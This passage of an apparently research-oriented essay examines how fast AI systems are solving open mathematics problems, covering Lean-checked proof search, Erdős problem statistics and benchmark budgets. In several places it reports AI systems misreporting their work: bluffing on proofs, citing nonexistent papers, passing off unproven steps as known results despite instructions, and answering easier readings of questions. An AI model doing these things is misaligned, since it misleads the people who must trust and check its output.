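Counting calendar years leaves out the extra effort. Counting effort in fixed amounts gives the constant-yield model with uncertainty about the rate. Counting percentage rises in effort is close to Cotton-Barratt's model, because each trial takes more effort than the one before.

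Davidson rejected fixed amounts of effort as a trial for AGI. If the number of researchers grew exponentially for a thousand years without success, that definition would still make the following year look as promising as ever. He preferred percentage rises partly because they follow from a standard economic model of research,

rate of progress = δ × L × A^φ,

in which A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. When φ is below 1, each 1 per cent rise in total research raises A by the same percentage. Davidson adds the assumption that every such rise in A has an equal chance of producing AGI. The evidence for φ below 1 comes from twentieth-century research and development, where the number of researchers grew exponentially while the rate of technological growth stayed roughly constant. Nobody has shown that the same value holds for pure mathematics.

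One reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the study, called the method useless because a "first trial" is not clear-cut and has no sensible probability. This objection is weaker for conjectures, which usually have a date and a record of similar cases, than for an informal question about agency, where nobody can say when work began.

Davidson also tried versions with several steps in sequence. After about 50 years of effort, the estimates from these versions were within a factor of two of the one-step estimate, because he assumed nothing about how many steps remained. Knowing how many remain changes the result much more. Using Laplace's high starting chance, he calculated that if one part of AGI was still missing in 2020, the chance of finishing by 2036 was 20 per cent, but if three independent parts were missing, it was 0.8 per cent. Researchers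 in agent foundations know whether a question has a precise statement yet. When it has none, they cannot use a forecast that allows for the possibility that only the proof is missing.

### Observations that would separate the models

The constant-yield model predicts that AI will speed up progress on all problems by a similar factor if they receive similar increases in effort. The spread-difficulty model predicts a burst of solutions and then a plateau. The staged model predicts that proofs will come quickly and new theories will come slowly.

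The share of open problems solved each year is a better test than the number solved, because the number falls even under constant yield. At a hundred times the old hazard rate, a list of 100 open problems would shrink to 55 after one year, 31 after two and 17 after three. The number solved each year would drop from 45 to 14 because fewer problems remained, but the share would stay at 45 per cent. Under spread difficulty, the share would fall too. The comparison needs steady effort and the same AI model throughout, since a better model could start a new burst of solutions and hide the plateau.

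A quicker test would be to raise the budget. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) is a set of 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026, that Bloom chose for their interest and difficulty. Each AI model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures (3 per cent), and the others solved none. If Epoch AI gave Astra $30,000 per conjecture, the total budget would be about $2 million. If every $300 spent on a conjecture has the same 2-in-68 chance of solving it, Astra should solve about 65 of the 68. If the costs of solving the remaining 66 are instead spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over the ten orders of magnitude above $300, it should solve about 15.

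People and AI systems had solved 17 of the conjectures by 29 October 2026. That total cannot show which of the two predictions is right, because it combines results from the $300 runs, Epoch AI's larger attempts, and outside work that had no common budget.

Even a clear plateau would leave some doubt, because each conjecture might have a constant chance of being solved per attempt, much higher for some than for others. The easier ones would be solved first and the rate would then fall, much as it does under spread difficulty. Repeated attempts at the same conjecture would help tell these cases apart. If success depends on luck, ten separate $300 attempts should do about as well as one $3,000 attempt, and a second run at a conjecture that Astra solved for $300 might well fail. If there is a threshold, attempts below it should always fail and attempts above it should always succeed. Real problems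 probably involve both, and Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that his fixed threshold leaves out luck.

If each unit of effort has the same chance on every problem, it shouldn't matter how many people have already tried. Under spread difficulty, neglected problems should be solved first, because it takes little work to multiply the total effort on them a hundredfold. Adamczewski and Bloom report that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved were obscure, and that the solutions were straightforward variations on known techniques. This favours spread difficulty, although they also point to three well-known problems that AI solved after mathematicians had written numerous papers about them.

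Results on FrontierMath Erdős can't count for or against the staged model, because every conjecture in it already has a precise statement in Lean. Bloom supplied some of that precision. Where Erdős had left a problem vague enough to be read as several different questions, Bloom chose the one he thought best captured its spirit, and the AI models started from that version.

To test the staged model, we need three dates for each question: when someone first asked it informally, when someone found a definition that other researchers adopted, and when someone proved the main result. If the model is right, AI will shorten the wait between definition and proof much more than the wait between question and definition. These data will accumulate slowly, because it can take years to see whether a definition lasts. If mathematicians built on definitions that AI systems proposed, that would be a quicker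 but weaker sign.

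## How do AI systems find and check proofs?

Making a hundred times as many attempts at a problem helps only if someone can identify the ones that worked. AI systems for mathematics differ mainly in how they check proofs. Some write proofs in Lean, which checks them automatically. Others write proofs in English, which people or language models then have to read and check. Many of the systems built in 2026 do both.

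### One small statement, from English to Lean

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, give a tiny theorem as an example: if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. Before Lean can check a proof of it, someone has to translate the sentence:

```
theorem swap_order (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
  sorry
```

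In this Lean example, ∧ means "and", → means "if … then", and `Prop` marks P and Q as statements. The word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. The user replaces it with tactics, short commands that each change what is left to prove.

| Tactic | What is left to prove |
|---|---|
| (none yet) | P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P |
| `intro h` | Q ∧ P, using the assumption h that P ∧ Q |
| `constructor` | Q and P, as two separate goals |
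| `exact h.right` | P |
| `exact h.left` | Nothing |

The left half of h is P, so if the user had typed `exact h.left` while the goal was Q, Lean would have returned an error within a fraction of a second. When no goals remain, Lean's kernel, a small program at the core of the software, checks the complete proof.

This translation took one line, but a research theorem may need many definitions and intermediate results in Lean before anyone can state it. In autoformalization, AI does that work. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that took two research papers on Erdős problems (questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős) and produced complete Lean proofs of all seven target theorems, in about 27,000 lines. In November, *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) reported that AI agents had just formalized Fermat's Last Theorem.

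### Learning from Lean's answers

Lean's responses can also train an AI system to find proofs. Google DeepMind built AlphaProof in this way. It works in a loop:

1. A neural network reads what is left to prove. It suggests several tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs.
2. A search program tries the tactics in Lean. It discards those that Lean rejects and looks further along the most promising paths.
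3. When the search reaches a complete proof, training adjusts the network to make similar tactics more likely in similar positions.

DeepMind had used much the same method for chess and Go. Every game of chess starts from the same position, whereas AlphaProof needed millions of different statements to practise on, and people had written far too few in Lean. A second language model therefore autoformalized about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements. Faulty translations did no harm, because they were still precise statements that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also practised on variants, such as simpler or more general cases, before returning to the original.

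Extra computation helped AlphaProof, but the returns diminished. Hubert and colleagues tested it on past non-geometry olympiad problems. It solved 33.2 per cent with an average of two minutes per problem on one of Google's AI chips, 43.7 per cent with 12 hours, 53.9 per cent with 50 days and 58.3 per cent with 500 days. Each tenfold increase added roughly four or five percentage points. The spread-difficulty model predicts this pattern, but the two largest budgets include the practice on variants, and the gains on undergraduate contest problems were less regular.

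### Writing, criticizing and revising in English

AlphaProof works best where people have already put the relevant mathematics into Lean. Aletheia, which Google DeepMind announced in February 2026, works in English and can draw on anything in the literature. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) describes its three parts, all of which use DeepMind's Gemini language model. A generator writes a solution, a verifier looks for mistakes, and a reviser tries to repair them. The process repeats until the verifier approves a solution or the system reaches a limit on attempts.

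A language model can find mistakes in a proof it has just written. Feng and colleagues found that it does so more reliably when the check is separate from the long reasoning that produced the proof. They suggest this may be because training rewards a model for bluffing when it cannot solve a problem, or because the reasoning contains so much apparent support for a wrong answer that the model accepts it.

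Aletheia can also return no solution, which saves mathematicians from reading a bad one. On a set of doctoral-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60 per cent, and more than 82 per cent of those answers were correct. Feng and colleagues also gave 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had answered correctly to Gemini Deep Think, an earlier system built on the same model. Deep Think solved eight, using about twice as much computation per problem as Aletheia. This comparison favours Aletheia because it includes only problems that Aletheia got right.

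Without internet access, the model cited papers that do not exist. After DeepMind trained it to use a search engine, it mostly cited real papers. It still sometimes cited them for results they do not contain, which a reader can notice only by looking up the paper.

### Planning in English, proving in Lean

A language model can supply the idea for a proof while another system works out the details in Lean. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes an early example from January 2026, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro wrote an informal argument and Harmonic's Aristotle system turned it into a proof that Lean accepted.

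DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus alternates repeatedly between planning and proving. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) describe the process in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*. A language model first sketches a proof in Lean, writing `sorry` wherever a step is missing. AlphaProof then tries to prove or disprove each missing step. If it proves one, the system inserts the proof into the sketch. If it disproves one, the language model receives the disproof and can change its plan.

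Erdős problem 125 concerns two sets of numbers. One contains the numbers whose digits in base 3 are all 0 or 1, and the other contains the numbers whose digits in base 4 are all 0 or 1. Add every member of one set to every member of the other. As we count up to larger and larger numbers, does the share of them that are sums of this kind stay above some fixed positive level? The question had been open since 1996, and AlphaProof Nexus answered it in the following steps:

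- The language model guessed that the answer was no and wrote a sketch with four missing steps.
- AlphaProof proved three of them in about ten minutes. It failed on the fourth, which contained most of the difficulty.
- The language model split the fourth step into smaller ones. It would first find places where a power of 3 is close to a power of 4, and then study the gaps between the sums near those places.
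- After several more revisions to the sketch, AlphaProof proved everything that was left in under three minutes.

Lean can check whether a proof is complete, but it can't determine which of two incomplete sketches is closer to success. AlphaProof Nexus therefore uses a cheaper language model to compare sketches in pairs and ranks them with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. Ten copies of the prover share the ranked sketches and build on the better ones.

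Much of this machinery turned out to be optional. Tsoukalas and colleagues also tried a simple version, in which separate copies of the language model wrote Lean code and read the error messages. It solved all nine Erdős problems that the full system had solved. The full system was two to five times cheaper on two of the problems they compared, but about half as cost-efficient on the others. The simple version solved none of the nine when they replaced its language model with a smaller one. The simple version's success with the larger model is encouraging for small fields of research. Hubert and colleagues thought that most academic groups could not afford to train a system like AlphaProof, but a group can rent a general language model and run Lean for free.

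In its failed attempts, the language model often left one missing step that simply restated the problem, even when its instructions forbade this. In other cases it labelled a missing step as a known result, but Tsoukalas and colleagues found that no such result existed. A tired reader might accept either in an English proof, but in Lean the missing step is still marked `sorry`, which shows that the proof is incomplete.

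Other groups have built similar systems. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026) describes one that pairs an English-language prover with a Lean prover, and reports that it solved ten open problems in two months.

### Many AI agents at once

Anyone with enough computing power can run thousands of copies of these systems, but copies that don't communicate tend to repeat one another's work. *Danus* (2026) describes a system in which one AI agent plans the work and several others write proofs. Results that pass a check go into a shared record that all the agents can use. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), Liu, who helped to develop Danus, reports that it solved a combinatorics problem in about five days. GPT-5.5 Pro had found no solution on its own.

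A shared record can spread errors as well as results. As *Turing Agent* (2026) points out, Danus relies on a language model to check each entry, not on a proof assistant. If the check misses a mistake, other AI agents may build on it. For example, Liu reports that three leading AI systems missed an error in a number theory paper over 12 rounds of review. A specialized checking system that Liu's group had built then found it.

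In September 2026 OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents to work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how OpenAI divided the agents into groups whose members could exchange messages. Some groups tried to prove that the motion of a fluid always stays smooth, and others tried to disprove it. After a while, OpenAI used its coding system, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the rest. After roughly 50 hours, about 100 agents reported a solution to a related problem. OpenAI then moved other agents over from different problems and gave them that solution to work from.

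OpenAI reported a proof after 88 hours. If all 10,000 AI agents ran the whole time, they did about 100 years of round-the-clock work. OpenAI executives told Axios that the solution cost "millions of dollars" (*OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the text generated for all the problems OpenAI attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Navier–Stokes accounted for 43 per cent of that text, or about $6.5 million.

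### Why automatic checking saves time

Suppose that one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, each attempt costs $1 in computation, and a mathematician charges $200 to check one. A correct proof then costs an average of

1,000 × ($1 + $200) = $201,000,

and nearly all of that pays for reading failures. If Lean checks each attempt for one cent, the cost falls to $1,010. The wait gets shorter too. A mathematician who checks five attempts a day needs 200 working days to get through 1,000, but a large group of computers can check them all at once.

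Two DeepMind projects show the difference. In December 2025, DeepMind ran Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems for a week, and the verifier accepted 212 answers. Mathematicians took until about 21 December to narrow these down, and then specialists had to examine what remained. More than two-thirds of the answers they could grade were wrong. DeepMind later ran AlphaProof Nexus on 353 Erdős problems. The system could make up to 3,000 rounds of revisions on each problem, and nobody had to read the failed attempts to identify them.

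Until recently, research mathematicians mostly couldn't use this advantage because writing a long proof in Lean took so much work. A reader's comment on *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), a post on John D. Cook's website, quotes Cook's estimate that people would need 132,800 hours to formalize OpenAI's proof by hand, or about 66 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours. Cook's figure is a rough estimate, but even if it is ten times too high, the work would still take people 13,280 hours.

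When checking a proof takes little effort, people can make more attempts, but even a million attempts will fail if each has practically no chance of success.

### What Lean cannot check

Suppose someone had mistyped the small theorem above as P ∧ Q → P ∧ Q. Lean would accept a correct one-line proof of this statement, even though it isn't the theorem the person wanted. Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement, so it can't detect this kind of mistake.

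This happened with Erdős problem 125. The original question was about "density", which has several precise meanings, and AlphaProof Nexus first solved a version that used the wrong one. The mathematicians corrected the statement, and the system solved that version too. It also solved a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green, but only for real-valued functions, and Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. A numerical search then found a candidate counterexample to the version he had intended, and AlphaProof Nexus proved that it worked.

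When DeepMind autoformalized 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, it required the system to prove that each formal definition gave the right first few terms. This catches a definition that produces the wrong sequence, but not a mistake in the formal statement of the conjecture about that sequence. Systems that work in English can also solve a different problem from the one intended. Aletheia tended to interpret questions in whichever way made them easiest to answer, and 50 of its 63 technically correct answers to Erdős problems did not address the question Erdős had meant.

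Fast proofs also make misstated problems easier to discover. If a famous problem turns out to have a trivial proof, someone has probably written it down wrongly, and trying a new version takes little effort. Mathematicians could therefore use AI to speed up formulation as well as proof. But in each of these cases, somebody already knew what the question meant or could ask the person who posed it. Neither is possible for a question in agent foundations whose meaning researchers have not yet agreed on.

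### Olympiad scores

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. AI companies have used it to measure progress since well before their systems could do research. The systems' methods have changed as much as their scores.

| Date | System | How it worked | Score out of 42 | Who checked the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
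| July 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | People translated the non-geometry problems into Lean; AlphaProof took two to three days per solution | 28 | Lean checked AlphaProof's three solutions |
| July 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | English, within the contest's time limit | 35 | IMO coordinators |
| July 2025 | An experimental OpenAI model | English, within the contest's time limit | 35 | Three former IMO medallists |
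| July 2026 | Huawei's Celia | The company gave only a general description | 42 (claimed) | The company announced its own score |
| July 2026 | Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | No human help, according to the company | 42 (claimed) | IMO organisers, according to the company |

Google DeepMind (2024) announced its 2024 result as the first at the level of a silver medallist. It was one point short of gold. The Express Tribune reported that Google's 2025 system, by contrast, worked entirely in natural language and kept to the four-and-a-half-hour limit. Willison quotes DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, as saying that IMO coordinators had officially graded and certified the 2025 result. OpenAI arranged its own grading, according to SpaceDaily.

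The evidence for the perfect AI scores of 2026 comes mostly from the people who announced them. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports the claims by Huawei and Xiaohongshu but no confirmation from the IMO. It also reports that an investor, Deedy Das, gave the problems to four other AI models and said that each scored the full 42 points. Seven of the 666 human contestants also scored 42.

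Even a perfect score was weak evidence that a system could solve open problems. Olympiad organisers choose problems that a talented teenager can solve in a few hours, so everyone knows that a short solution exists, usually a few pages long and using only standard theorems from school mathematics. A research problem may depend on techniques scattered across a large literature, or on concepts that nobody has invented yet. Hubert and colleagues made this point about AlphaProof themselves, describing the step to research as one from solving problems to building theories. Their caution is supported by a later test in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran AlphaProof by itself on the nine Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus had solved. It solved none, although it did not have the practice on variants that it had used at the IMO.

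### First Proof

First Proof came closer to testing the work mathematicians do. On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas, or intermediate results, from their own research. They had proved all ten but had not published the proofs, so an AI system could not look them up, though a sketch of one proof was online. They published their proofs after the deadline on 13 February.

Aletheia solved six of the ten problems, according to most of the experts DeepMind consulted. They were unanimous about five of the solutions, and five of seven experts accepted the sixth. OpenAI claimed that an internal model had solved six, but one solution soon proved wrong, and the company acknowledged that people had given the model some guidance. Together, the two systems solved eight of the ten, while publicly available models had solved only two.

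Aletheia's score of six combines the better results from two runs, which used different versions of Gemini. One run solved four problems and the other solved five. Both runs answered the same six problems, so the verifier approved 12 answers, nine of which were correct. Of the other three, one was based on a misreading of the question, one had a critical flaw, and the experts judged the third inadequate. That is a good record for a system that works in English, but a mathematician would still have to read every answer before relying on it.

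Feng and colleagues considered only one of Aletheia's six solutions substantial enough to publish by itself. That solution also took about ten times as much computation as any problem they had tried before. The other lemmas were technical steps in larger projects, and mathematicians had already decided they were worth proving. First Proof therefore measured how well AI could help with research that people had planned, on statements they already knew how to settle.

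## What do the Erdős problems show about the rate of solving?

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in papers and letters, and offered cash prizes for some. Many concern whole numbers or graphs (networks of points joined by lines). In 2023 Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website, because he found it hard to track which ones had been solved. By early 2026 the list had 1,179 problems, which Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes as ranging from minor curiosities to central open problems.

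Bloom's list of Erdős problems is the closest thing mathematics has to a steady count of solutions before and after AI. He started it before AI systems could solve any of the problems, and anyone can look up when a problem's status changed. But Bloom warns on the site that "open" reflects only his current belief, which roughly means that at least one professional mathematician has searched for a published solution and not found one. When a problem changes to "solved", someone may have just proved it or may have found an old proof, such as one from 1977.

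### The count before and after AI

Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* gives a baseline of 111 problems that changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, some of which mathematicians had solved years earlier. Willems (2026), in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, tracked the statuses from September 2025 onwards and found 171 such changes in the following twelve full months.

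Bloom was adding problems throughout, so the share of open problems that changed status is a fairer measure than the number. In an April 2024 MetaFilter post, *You won't remember all my Erdős problems*, escabeche (2024) counted 589 problems, of which 159 were solved and 430 were open. The number of open problems had grown to 640 by September 2025 and about 700 by early 2026. The averages below are rough estimates from these counts.

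| Period | Changes to "solved" | Changes per month | Average number open | Share per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 to August 2025 | 111 | 5.6 | 535 | 12% |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | 96 | 16 | 670 | 29% |
| April to September 2026 | 75 | 12.5 | 670 | 22% |

On this measure the pace roughly doubled, which is much less than the news coverage of AI and the Erdős problems might suggest. Some of that increase may not be due to AI, because Bloom added a comment section in August 2025, just before the rise began, that let strangers work on problems together. On the other hand, some strong mathematicians withdrew. Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he had stopped trying because there was no point once AI had started to solve them. If others did the same, AI replaced some human solutions as well as adding new ones, and its contribution was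 larger than the increase in the total.

The rate of solving was lower in the second half of the year than in the first, although AI systems improved greatly in between. The spread-difficulty model predicts a burst followed by a slowdown. However, the database records the date of each update, not the date of the proof, so a backlog of unchecked proofs would also make the later months look slow.

The 12 per cent baseline is at least twelve times the hazard rate for famous conjectures, which is between 0.59 and 1 per cent a year. AI cannot explain that difference, because people were already solving the Erdős problems this quickly before AI systems had any effect. Bloom's website drew attention to problems that almost nobody had been working on, and visitors recognized some that they already knew how to solve.

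In the latest full count, for 17 October 2026, Willems lists 576 of the 1,221 problems as resolved and 645 as unresolved. Published totals differ partly because a problem can be unsolved in several ways. Of the 645, 593 are "open" and 25 are "falsifiable", meaning a finite computation could disprove them. Huschenbeth (2026), in *Open Erdös Problems Milestone*, notes that the website's colours treat "open", "falsifiable" and "verifiable" as unsolved, and those three labels cover 625 problems. These totals exclude the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026, because nobody had yet changed any problem's status that month.

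### What AI contributed

Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026) reported in February that AI tools had helped solve around 100 Erdős problems. That figure is hard to reconcile with the database, where Willems found only 88 changes from open to solved, with or without AI's help, between October 2025 and the end of February 2026. The total comes closer to 100 if it includes problems that were already solved when Bloom added them to the list. According to Semafor, AI helped at first by finding existing solutions to similar problems, and it produced an original, valid proof in at least two cases.

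Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, set up a public wiki that separates these cases into literature search, formalization, joint work and proofs that AI produced by itself.

Many of the early successes came from searching the literature. Google's Gemini, for example, found a passing remark in a 1981 paper that answered problem 1089. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems marked open, but all ten solutions were already in the literature. Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Bloom called an OpenAI executive's post about these solutions "a dramatic misrepresentation". Two amateurs, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, made a similar mistake. On Christmas morning they announced that a language model had solved problem 333, but a few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős himself had published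 a solution in 1977.

These searches are useful to mathematicians, but they are not evidence of how fast anyone can prove new theorems. They do show that some problems were solved much sooner than the list implied.

Formalization produced the most visible change in the database. In September 2025, the database recorded Lean solutions for about 3 of 352 resolved problems, and by October 2026 it recorded them for 313 of 576. These figures do not separate AI's work from people's. Problem 728, a question about divisibility, is partly an example of formalization. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle solved it together, with Barreto and Price running the systems, and this time nobody found an earlier solution.

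Joint work is harder to distinguish from proofs AI produced alone. Problem 1196 concerns the possible size of sets in which no number divides any other. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem* credits AI with the solution, but the paper presenting it lists Price, Barreto, Tao and several other mathematicians as authors. Price says he does not know enough mathematics to check the language models' output. He asks a fresh copy of the chatbot to criticize each attempt, and then he and Barreto look for an expert willing to read the result.

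Problem 281, from number theory, is a clearer case of a standalone proof. Neel Somani obtained the proof from GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* quotes Tao calling it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem. Earlier proofs may have influenced the model, but Tao found its argument "rather different" from them.

### The unit distance conjecture

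The solutions from early 2026 were mostly short and relied on standard techniques. But on 20 May, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures.

Among *n* points on a flat surface, some pairs may be exactly one unit apart. If the points are in a row with one unit between neighbours, there are *n* − 1 such pairs. A square grid with the right spacing has somewhat more. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that no arrangement has many more than the grid: for every ε > 0, however small, the number of pairs is less than *n*^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough. OpenAI's model disproved this by showing that, for some fixed ε > 0, there are arrangements of as many points as you like with more than *n*^(1+ε) such pairs.

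The construction uses algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. OpenAI said that the model was general-purpose, not built for mathematics. Nine mathematicians commented on the proof in a companion paper. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the proof to a leading journal without hesitation. People substantially improved the result within weeks. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, then used related techniques to disprove a version of another old conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

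Anthropic employees soon said that their model Claude Mythos could also disprove the conjecture, often by a different route. This suggests that OpenAI's success was not a fluke, but it is weaker evidence than the original disproof because Anthropic's team already knew the conjecture was false, so they knew which answer to look for.

### How often attempts fail

A large number of solutions does not show that any particular attempt is likely to work, because estimating a success rate also requires a record of the failures. In late November 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*, a new website called Left to Solve reported 2,616 solutions from volunteers' AI agents. Many of the problems came from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, and some of the proofs answered incorrect Lean translations of the questions.

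Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven list attempts at the Erdős problems on their site, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, which labels an attempt "accepted" only if someone has verified it and there is a citation. In January 2026, The Decoder put the actual success rate at 1 to 2 per cent, with most of the successes on easier problems. Google DeepMind, Epoch AI and OpenAI have also disclosed how many problems their tests included.

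| Date of test or report | AI system | Problems tried | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Aletheia | 700 Erdős problems | 13, including 9 with forgotten earlier solutions | 1.9% (0.6% new) |
| May 2026 | AlphaProof Nexus | 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems | 9 | 2.5% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 68 difficult Erdős conjectures | 2 | 2.9% |
| October 2026 | An unreleased OpenAI model | About 4,000 problems from across mathematics | About 234 (claimed) | 5.9% |

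AlphaProof Nexus's nine solutions unambiguously resolved only four Erdős problems, according to Epoch AI. The nine Lean statements come from seven problems, and in the other three the system proved some parts and not others, solved only a variant, or gave an answer that depends on what "density" means. The cost was a few hundred dollars per problem. *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026), a Russian news report, states that two of the questions had been open for 56 years.

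The figure for OpenAI's October release is the least certain. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the release covers 372 problems and that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 per cent of them. Only 42 per cent of the 372 came with a complete Lean proof, and nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. But OpenAI might have solved more problems with a higher budget. Most results used an average of about three hours of computing at the level of its ChatGPT Pro subscription, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

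The first three percentages are similar, but they come from problems of different difficulty. Aletheia tried problems of every level. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom picked his 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open, choosing only those whose solution by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of that standard. Astra's 3 per cent is therefore a much better result than Aletheia's 2 per cent.

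Astra's score may still be too low, because the benchmark accepts only Lean proofs. A model can find a correct argument and then run out of money translating it into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the unit distance conjecture as an example. OpenAI's proof was 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the original proof could cite.

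Success rates also depend on how people prompt the model. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they learned to describe the problem as easier than it was. A low rate in January 2026 may partly reflect poor prompts.

### Spending more on the same conjectures

Epoch AI gave Astra further attempts at the 68 conjectures, many with larger budgets. These attempts were not systematic, but they come close to the test that would distinguish the constant-yield model from the spread-difficulty model, which is to raise the budget.

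| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures, between two and five at each, and solved none. Altogether it solved 5 of the 68 for more than $220,000. The benchmark run had solved two for about $20,000, so the other three cost an average of roughly $67,000 each.

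The total is about 11 times the benchmark's budget. Under the assumptions of the earlier $30,000 example, the constant-yield model predicts about 19 solutions and the spread-difficulty model about nine. The actual number, five, is closer to the spread-difficulty prediction. However, both calculations are unreliable because they are based on only two solutions. Epoch AI also split the money among separate attempts, each of which had to start again.

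The pattern of repeats is stronger evidence. Astra succeeded in 14 of the 192 attempts counted here, or about 7 per cent. If that were its chance on every conjecture, the probability of solving a given conjecture in all six of six attempts would be less than one in a million. Some conjectures were well within Astra's reach, but most were far beyond it at these budgets. Luck mattered for a few in between, such as 548 and 571.

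Better models can move that boundary quickly. Many of the 17 solutions known by the end of October were in OpenAI's release that month. Bloom had chosen the list in August, so nobody could have selected the conjectures to fit the results. Before AI, mathematicians solved problems on the whole Erdős list at a rate of 12 per cent a year. At that rate, they would have solved about two of Bloom's conjectures in three months, and at the 1 per cent rate for famous conjectures, probably none.

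Many of the 17 solutions come from one release, so they are not all independent, and some may need correction. But Bloom chose problems for which solving one should not immediately solve another, and Epoch AI's own attempts had already produced five checked solutions. These results are much better evidence that the old pace no longer holds than the doubling across the whole list. The evidence applies to precise questions in the fields Erdős liked, where language models have done better than in most of mathematics.

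### Neglected problems and resistant problems

Some problems stay open for 50 years because nobody tries them, and others because many people try and fail. A problem's age alone doesn't show which kind it is. Suppose mathematicians have spent a tenth of a researcher-year on one 50-year-old problem and 500 researcher-years on another. If an AI system does the equivalent of one more researcher-year on each, the total effort rises elevenfold on the first and by 0.2 per cent on the second.

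Many of the Erdős problems that AI solved were neglected. Bloom says that mathematicians had forgotten them until his website made them popular. Solving them shows that AI can easily supply the attention they lacked, but not that it can solve problems that experts have tried and failed to solve. When we read that AI has solved a problem that was open for 56 years, we also need to know how many people worked on it and for how long. Nobody records this systematically. Published partial results and prizes give some indication, though Bloom's selection includes many problems with no prize and leaves out some with large ones.

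Problem 1 was not neglected. Erdős called it perhaps his first serious problem, and it dates from 1931, when he was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} works, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, which has a smaller largest member. Erdős asked how small the largest member, N, can be in a set of *n* numbers. He conjectured that N is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. In 1998 Tom Bohman showed that the fraction could be no more than about 0.22, and nobody had improved on that. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that N can fall below any fixed fraction of 2^*n* if *n* is large enough. Its first successful attempt cost $405.

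A problem can stay open for decades and still have a short solution. Problem 548 is a conjecture from 1962 about how many connections a network needs before it must contain every tree (a network without loops) of a given size. Mathematicians had proved many special cases. Epoch AI describes Astra's proof of the full conjecture as surprisingly short and elegant. The proof works by counting certain orderings of the network's points in two ways and comparing the totals.

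A history of failed proofs can also be misleading when a conjecture is false. Mathematicians generally believed the unit distance conjecture, so they probably spent more effort trying to prove it than looking for a counterexample. The conjectures in Problems 1 and 74 also turned out to be false. Three examples are too few to tell how common this is, but people who expect a conjecture to be true have less reason to search for a counterexample, and an AI system can try both with little extra work.

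Few people have worked on agent foundations, so its precisely stated problems are probably more like the neglected Erdős problems than the resistant ones. If so, AI could solve some of them soon, even if it can't settle famous conjectures. But Erdős had already done part of the work by asking questions that others could make precise. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that in his own research "discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much more difficult than proving them".

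## Which famous problems fell in 2026, and which did not?

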